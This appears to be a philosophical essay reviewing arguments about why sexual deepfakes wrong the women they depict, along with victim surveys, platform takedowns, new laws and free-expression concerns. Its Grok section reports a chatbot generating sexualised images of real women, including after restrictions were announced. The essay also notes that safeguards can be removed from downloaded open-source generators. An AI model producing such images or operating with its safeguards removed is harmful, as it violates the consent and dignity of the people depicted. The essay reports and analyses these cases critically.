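Even if the propaganda argument is entirely right, it explains only why sexual deepfakes are bad for women in general. The woman in the video has a complaint of her own, which she would have even if the video had no effect on how anyone thinks about women. Benn raises this objection to arguments about harm to women as a group. She is sympathetic to those arguments and objects only that they don't explain how a deepfake wrongs the person it depicts.

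Benn's own explanation is that making pornography of someone requires that person's consent. Agreeing to have sex is not agreeing to be filmed, which is why it is wrong to hide a camera in a holiday flat even if the sex it records is consensual. An image can be "of" someone by looking like them or by deriving from a photograph of them, and a typical sexual deepfake is of the woman in both ways. Even an innocent holiday snap can come to need this consent because, as Benn points out, context can turn an ordinary picture into pornography. She borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Rea, who observed that the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe would be pornography in *Hustler* but wasn't in *Life*. Adding explicit material to a snapshot changes its context even more drastically.

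Benn thinks consent explains the wrong better than privacy does, because a deepfake reveals nothing about the woman's private life. Her account also has the advantage of not depending on evidence about how pornography affects viewers.

The philosopher Carl Öhman devised a harder case. A man uses a woman's public photographs to make a sexual deepfake of her, with technology that guarantees nobody else will ever see or know about it. Öhman thinks most people would say the man has done something wrong, yet many of the same people see nothing wrong with a private sexual fantasy. His explanation of the difference is close to Habgood-Coote's view. He argues that the video belongs to a larger practice that degrades women, even though it looks harmless in isolation, and that its moral significance "lies in the political and social system in which it takes place".

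Kirkpatrick replies that if the video showed a rich, white, heterosexual man, most people would still think the maker had wronged him, so gender inequality can't be the whole explanation. He proposes instead that people have authority over the use of their face and voice to generate new performances. He compares a deepfake to a forged cheque. If I owe you £50 and you forge my signature on a cheque for that amount, you get only what you were due, but you have still wronged me, because signing it was up to me. He says painting someone's portrait is different because the painter interprets the person rather than processing their features as raw material.

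This last distinction seems doubtful for sexual images. A skilled painter could make an explicit, photorealistic picture of a colleague, and she would surely have much the same complaint as if he had used a computer. Benn's account handles this case better, since it requires consent for any pornography that uses a person's likeness. Kirkpatrick also admits that some readers won't share his intuition about the secret video, and has little to say to them.

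Habgood-Coote could accept either account, since the propaganda argument is compatible with women having a claim over their own images. But he needs something like Benn's, because his norm against passing off inaccurate recordings as real doesn't rule out a sexual deepfake with "fake" written across it. To condemn that deepfake, he also needs a norm about consent.

### Harm without belief

Rini and Cohen describe another harm that doesn't require anyone to be fooled. They tell a legend, almost certainly untrue, about Lyndon Johnson in a Texas election. Johnson tells an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. When the aide protests that nobody will believe it, Johnson says he knows, but he wants to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen think that forcing someone to speak in this way, as a deepfake can, harms them as a speaker even if the denial works.

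This casts doubt on Habgood-Coote's remark that politicians can always present counter-evidence, because having to present it is already a burden, and a heavier one for people without press officers. Flynn and colleagues found that having to prove an image fake was the main harm that set deepfakes apart from leaks of genuine pictures. Stella asked, "How do I prove that's not me?" and dreaded having to explain herself to a male police officer.

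In *Video on demand* (2021), Harris argues that a sexual deepfake can lead viewers to associate the woman it depicts with sex, even if they know she never did what it shows. The association may then affect how they treat her. This usefully adds to Habgood-Coote's argument, since he doesn't explain how pictures that nobody believes could influence anyone. It could be one way the propaganda works, if the association also spreads to women in general, as Cavedon-Taylor suggests it might. But Harris offers his account as a plausible hypothesis, and experiments would be needed to show how strong such associations are and how long they last.

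Mahr looks instead at the effect on the target. She calls sexual deepfakes "visual coercion", a way to humiliate and frighten a woman by controlling how she appears. Her main example is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. In 2018 someone circulated a fake pornographic video of her in retaliation for her outspokenness. Few people believed it, but it set off a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats. The same video can both coerce Ayyub and serve as propaganda in Habgood-Coote's sense, which is aimed at an audience.

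Not every case involves coercion. Several of the perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed described the pictures as a joke. One man said his group hadn't cared about the woman's side because they didn't expect the pictures to get back to her. People who have been caught or feel guilty have reasons to play down what they did, and ten interviews are too few to generalise from. But if the man was telling the truth, he wasn't trying to intimidate her and didn't think she mattered, which is the attitude Habgood-Coote expects sexist propaganda to encourage.

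### How many deepfakes, and how many victims?

Writers on this subject often say that 96 or 98 per cent of deepfakes are pornographic. The lower figure comes from Deeptrace's 2019 report, and the higher from a 2023 survey by Security Hero, which Mahr describes as a tech blog. Both are shares of the deepfake videos the companies found online, so they leave out still pictures, cloned voices, and anything shared in private chats, where classmates would be likely to see a deepfake of a schoolgirl. They also date from before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a description, so they are a poor guide to the share today.

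Writers also report the figures inconsistently. Benn cites Deeptrace for the claim that 99 per cent of pornographic deepfakes used women's faces, while Jacobsen and Simpson cite the same report for 100 per cent. Rini and Cohen say that 96 per cent of online deepfakes are pornographic, but Kirkpatrick makes the stronger claim that 96 per cent are non-consensual pornography. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the basic pattern, which the 2025 count of adapted image generators confirmed. But the percentages are shares of videos, so we can't use them to work out how many people have been victims.

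For that we need surveys, and their results differ enormously. Flynn and colleagues collected the main ones:

| Survey | Who took part | Share reporting that they had been victims |
|---|---|---|
| Several studies of adults | Adults | 1.8 to 14.1 per cent |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States | 6 per cent |
| Steel | People aged 13 to 17 | 36.3 per cent |

Thorn's figure amounts to about 72 people. If Steel's figure is right, more than one in three teenagers know that someone has used AI to make a sexual image of them without their consent. Age differences can't plausibly explain a sixfold gap, so the surveys must differ in their samples or questions. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, notes that academics don't define deepfakes consistently, which makes such comparisons harder. Victims can also report only the images they know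 about. The safest conclusion is that sexual deepfakes have affected at least several per cent of young people in the United States.

In the interviews, victims described anxiety, depression and shame, and Stella said she drank very heavily. Kim, who works with children in a small town, feared that someone would report her to her employer, and she gave up social media. Ashanti worried that a background check would turn up the picture, perhaps 20 years later. The researchers had looked for people with these experiences, so we can't infer from the interviews how typical such severe effects are.

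### Will the harm fade?

Viola and Voto (2023), in *Designed to abuse?*, are cautiously optimistic. They argue that intimate images appeal to abusers and hurt victims largely because we treat photographs as evidence and they seem to put us in contact with the person they show. They expect people to stop treating photographs this way as deepfakes spread, so abusers will have much less reason to share intimate images. This would apply to genuine pictures too, since a victim could plausibly say they were fake.

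If sexual deepfakes are propaganda, there is less reason for hope. Propagandists have long used drawings, which people don't take as evidence, so a loss of trust in photographs wouldn't stop them. More deepfakes would mean more propaganda. Ayyub's case also counts against the prediction, because the deepfake harmed her even though most people didn't believe it was real.

Viola and Voto can reply that they expect pictures to lose their emotional force as well as their credibility, and that propaganda doesn't work if it doesn't move people. But pictures can lose their credibility and still provoke strong emotions. Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift caused an outcry in early 2024, more than six years after the first such videos of her had appeared on Reddit. There was still demand in January 2026, when hundreds of Grok's sexualised pictures of women appeared on X within days. A general loss of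 trust would probably help people like Taylor, whose manager believed what he saw, but do much less for people like Ayyub.

Viola and Voto allow that the change may take a long time, so these cases don't refute them. They suspect that younger people are already becoming more sceptical of photographs. If so, this scepticism has not yet protected them, because the highest rate in any of the surveys came from teenagers.

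## Changing norms, platforms and laws

Changing what people make and share is the alternative to waiting for people to stop believing photographs, and waiting would leave many victims unprotected for years. Habgood-Coote's model for this change is American news photography around 1900, when photographers turned "fake" from a fairly neutral word into a professional insult.

### How "fake" became an insult

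Habgood-Coote takes this history from the journalism historian Andie Tucher, who argues in *I believe in faking* (2017) that a debate about manipulated pictures helped mark the boundaries of the new profession of photojournalism.

Newspaper reporters had the same debate first. In the mid-1880s they borrowed "fake" from the theatre and the underworld, and used it to mean adding invented details to a true story. A trade journal called this "not exactly lying". If a professor had disgraced himself over a washed-out blonde of 23, a reporter might describe her as a charming brunette of 16. By the late 1890s, papers such as the *New York Times* were promoting themselves as factual, and reporters who wanted to be seen as professionals disowned the practice. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensational *New York World* put up newsroom signs that read, "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!"

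Commercial and artistic photographers then adopted "faking", already a discredited word, as their term for retouching. One of them reportedly delighted a 1902 meeting by declaring "I believe in faking". News photographers instead accused their rivals of faking. Trade journals exposed a newspaper that had printed a picture of the wrong city on fire, and another that had paid a young woman ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds for a staged photograph of a suicide. The journals mostly ignored modest retouching of snow or sky, which nearly everyone did.

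In his piece for Cardiff University, Habgood-Coote calls the American illustrated press of the 1880s and 1890s perhaps the best historical model for what pessimists about deepfakes fear. He argues that if the pessimists were right, the many faked pictures it printed should have made readers sceptical of newspaper photographs in general. Instead, photographers argued about standards and built a profession around them.

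Tucher's evidence supports Habgood-Coote's claims about photographers better than his claims about readers. Tucher found that photographs hardly appeared in the mass daily press in those decades, that many readers preferred engravings, and that people had little reason to expect a photograph of a current event to be especially truthful. So readers, unlike viewers of video today, had little trust to lose, and news photographers were building that trust more or less from nothing.

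Technology, as well as norms, contributed to the change. Smaller cameras, faster shutters and better flashes made it easier to photograph real events, which presumably reduced the temptation to stage them. Professional standards also need constant enforcement. In 2015 the World Press Photo competition disqualified 20 per cent of its finalists, mostly for excessive editing. It then published a detailed code of ethics, but still disqualified 16 per cent the next year.

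### What Habgood-Coote proposes

Habgood-Coote suggests using "deepfake" the way the news photographers used "fake", as an accusation rather than a reference to deep learning. Communities would use the word to police their members. His precedent for this policing is #YourSlipIsShowing, a hashtag that Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. He suggests this cautiously ("perhaps there is some mileage"), but he argues for it more fully than for anything else, because his history of photography is meant to support it.

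In a single sentence, Habgood-Coote also suggests removing the money from deepfake pornography, banning deepfake forums on mainstream sites, and taking down open-source tools (programs whose code anyone can copy). He thinks these steps might be cheaper and more effective than developing detection software, but gives no costs or results for either. He argues that making a convincing deepfake took practical know-how, which a society could partly lose. A footnote cites research on how close the United States came to "uninventing" nuclear weapons. His argument is much weaker now that programs do most of the skilled work, but cutting off the money could still work, since a site that can't take payments is less worth running.

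He mentions media reform only in passing and doesn't say which reforms he wants.

Habgood-Coote's plan to make "deepfake" an insult also conflicts with his own definition, under which an honest holiday snapshot can be a deepfake. Nobody should be accused of wrongdoing for making one. For the insult to work, "deepfake" would have to mean something like a deceptive or non-consensual fake.

### The trouble with accusing words

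In *Stop Talking about Fake News!* (2019), Habgood-Coote had been much warier of this kind of language. He advised academics and journalists to drop "fake news" and "post-truth" because the terms had no stable meaning, added nothing to words like "lie" and "unreliable", and served as propaganda. He called "fake news" an epistemic slur, a word used to insult a source and direct the hearer to distrust it, and described this use as a form of policing. In a short piece for a University of Bristol blog, he warned that even well-intentioned users might slip into "intellectual policing".

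So it is odd that he recommends a term of criticism and community policing four years later. The recommendation is partly defensible, though. He thought "fake news" was a useful insult because it was too vague for anyone to contest. "Deepfake" is clearer, and someone accused of making one can produce the original file or other witnesses. He also wants to aim the word at people who pass off particular recordings as genuine, whereas politicians used "fake news" to discredit whole news organisations.

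But nobody can confine an insult to the right targets. A politician caught on tape already has a reason to call the tape a deepfake, and a more damning word would do more harm to whoever recorded it. Habgood-Coote's earlier paper makes a better suggestion, which is to keep descriptive words separate from insulting ones. It also points out that changing a word's meaning is slow. Activists began reclaiming "queer" in the late 1980s, and he wasn't sure they had fully succeeded. "Deepfake" can remain a description, because "forgery" and "sexual abuse" already condemn what people do with deepfakes.

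### Who has a reputation to lose?

All these proposals rest on the premise that we know much more about designing better social practices than about neutralising a harmful technology. Habgood-Coote supports this premise with the photographers and the hashtag, which are both favourable cases. News photographers worked for editors who could dismiss them, and they wanted the public to trust their pictures, whereas someone who posts a sexual deepfake under a false name has no such reputation to protect.

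The photographers' norm also never stopped other people from faking pictures. Commercial studios went on retouching, and the *Graphic* was still printing composographs decades later. The norm did give readers some newspapers whose pictures they could trust, which helps a lot if the problem is how to learn from the news. But knowing that respectable newspapers wouldn't print a sexual deepfake doesn't help the woman depicted in it.

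Tucher (2023) observes in *Not Exactly Lying* that many "fake journalists" now claim to be the only objective ones. According to Columbia News's summary of the book, Tucher argues that news doesn't have to be true as long as it looks true.

The hashtag is a poor guide to sexual deepfakes for another reason. Exposure ruins a false account because the account depends on people believing in it, but showing that a sexual deepfake is fake may do little to reduce the humiliation and can draw more viewers to it.

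Not every abuser is an anonymous stranger, though. One man in the Australian interviews had friends who could have objected, but the group hadn't cared about the woman's side. Norms among classmates or colleagues might matter a lot in such cases, but Habgood-Coote has no evidence about how to change them.

Habgood-Coote could best reply to the problem of anonymous abusers by pointing out that they depend on companies that aren't anonymous. A web host, payment firm or app store has customers and a reputation, much as a newspaper did in 1905. The history of MrDeepFakes, once the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shows both the promise and the limits of relying on such companies. Mahr recounts that Reddit banned its deepfakes forum after it had gathered more than 100,000 followers, and that the material then moved elsewhere. Specialised sites soon appeared and drew over 134 million views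 within 18 months. MrDeepFakes opened in 2018 and outlasted years of public condemnation before closing in May 2025, with a notice that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently. The notice didn't identify the provider or explain its decision.

One company's withdrawal therefore seems to have achieved what disapproval hadn't, but it is much less clear that it reduced the number of deepfakes. Showing a reduction would require counts of videos or visits on rival sites before and after the closure, and the Reddit ban gives us reason to expect that some users moved elsewhere. Mahr reports that other marketplaces still take custom orders and offer bounties for fakes of particular women, but she doesn't say how many.

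A related case gives a rough measure of displacement. Civitai, a site where people share adapted image generators, banned those depicting real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that another host, Hugging Face, held more than 5,000 of them. This is far fewer than the almost 35,000 that researchers had counted before, so the ban may have made the generators harder to find without getting rid of them.

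### What the new laws do

Recent laws are a test of Habgood-Coote's view that social measures can work, though he offers no legislative programme himself. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a complaints system under which they must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

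England and Wales have gone further. Since February 2026 it has been a crime there to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. The British government also used its Crime and Policing Bill to try to ban tools designed to undress people in photographs. A narrower 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such images and then sharing them publicly, where this is likely to cause serious harm. So the English offence covers the secret video in Öhman's example, but the directive does not.

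These laws have gaps. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026) examines threats to release a fabricated sexual image unless the victim pays, complies or keeps quiet. The harm starts with the threat, when there may be nothing online to remove. The article argues that the UK's Online Safety Act deals badly with this because it treats deepfakes mainly as content for platforms to find and take down.

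Mahr adds that successful prosecutions remain fairly rare, partly because the police struggle to identify perpetrators and the platforms are often in other countries. A law that leads to few prosecutions may still deter people or push companies to act. But there seems to be no before-and-after count showing that any of these laws has reduced the number of sexual deepfakes.

### Grok, and what technology can do

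The pictures that Grok made in early 2026 led both X and regulators to act. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By the end of the month, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission had both opened formal investigations. The new restrictions worked poorly at first. Reuters reporters who tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues still got sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, while chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

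Those rivals could presumably have made the pictures too, so the companies differed largely in what they had decided to allow. A refusal is both a technical remedy, because engineers have to train the model or add a filter, and a social one, because people decide what the product should refuse, and customers, payment firms and regulators can pressure them. Habgood-Coote's contrast between social and technological solutions therefore doesn't fit one of the most promising remedies. However, refusals only restrict people who use a company's own service. Someone who downloads an open-source generator can often remove the safeguards.

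Detection software deserves more credit than Habgood-Coote gives it. He doubts that it will do better than skilled human investigators, and he rightly points out that the usual comparisons use untrained people. But few victims have access to a skilled investigator. For someone like Stella, who didn't know how to prove that a picture wasn't of her, a reliable program would be useful. It would not show whether she had consented, which Mahr considers the more basic question. Current programs also tend to give a probability, which someone still has to interpret. And, as Rini warned, forgers adapt to them.

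Provenance labels record where a picture came from and whether a program made it. They could help a broadcaster show that its footage is genuine, if camera makers, editors and viewers all use them. They would help a bystander whose phone doesn't add them, or the target of a sexual deepfake, less.

### Mahr's combined proposal

Mahr thinks no single measure is enough and proposes combining several. Platforms that persistently fail to remove non-consensual deepfakes would face penalties, especially if their algorithms or advertising had promoted them. Victims would gain a right to have AI-generated intimate images deleted, modelled on the EU's "right to erasure", and could seek damages from companies that knowingly helped abusers. Schools would teach the ethics of consent as well as how to spot a fake, and victims would get counselling, legal aid and help getting images removed.

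Mahr's approach is similar to Habgood-Coote's, but Mahr puts most of the responsibility on institutions, while Habgood-Coote looks first to communities. Mahr's emphasis is an improvement, because institutions are easier to hold to account than anonymous users.

The weakest part of her plan is a voluntary register where people could record that nobody may use their likeness in synthetic images. She rejects a rival scheme based on biometric identifiers because unrelated people can look alike and a central database would threaten privacy. But image generators would also need a way to match faces to her register, which would raise much the same problems. The register would also rely on potential victims taking precautions, which she criticises in other approaches.

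### Deepfakes worth protecting

Measures strong enough to stop abuse could also suppress legitimate speech. In *Freedom of expression meets deepfakes*, Barber (2023) gives the example of Bruno Sartori, a Brazilian comedian who uses deepfakes to mock anti-democratic politicians. Sartori knows his enemies would like to blur the difference between his work and malicious fakes so they could shut him down.

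Barber rejects a rule that would protect overt deepfakes, which the audience is meant to recognise as fake, and restrict covert ones. Someone would have to tell covert fakes from genuine recordings, and political bias could affect that judgement. An overt fake can also become a covert one. An educational video made in Pakistan showed a child being kidnapped. People later passed it off as real, and several people died in the riots that followed.

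Barber concludes that the measures likely to work against deepfakes raise no new free-expression problems. Laws against fraud, harassment and defamation already limit speech, and he thinks the law could treat non-consensual sexual deepfakes as harassment or defamation. The 48-hour rule in the United States is a good test of his view, because a platform that risks a penalty for leaving a picture up has little reason to defend a satirist whose target complains. This is a real problem, but copyright complaints have long created the same incentive.

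His two legal categories don't cover every sexual deepfake. One clearly marked as fake may not defame anyone, and one its maker keeps secret doesn't harass anyone. A law based on consent can cover both, but it has to leave room for satire. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* accepts that European human rights law can protect even sexualised satire of politicians. It distinguishes such satire from cases like that of Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, who became the target of pornographic deepfakes during an election campaign. Deepfakes of that kind can coerce women into leaving public life.

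Habgood-Coote needs a similar distinction. He considers a norm against sharing any deepfake video, which would apply to Sartori as well as to the abusers. The news photographers he admires objected to photographs of staged suicides but not to minor retouching. Norms against passing off fakes as real and against using people's likenesses sexually without their consent would allow Sartori to continue her work.
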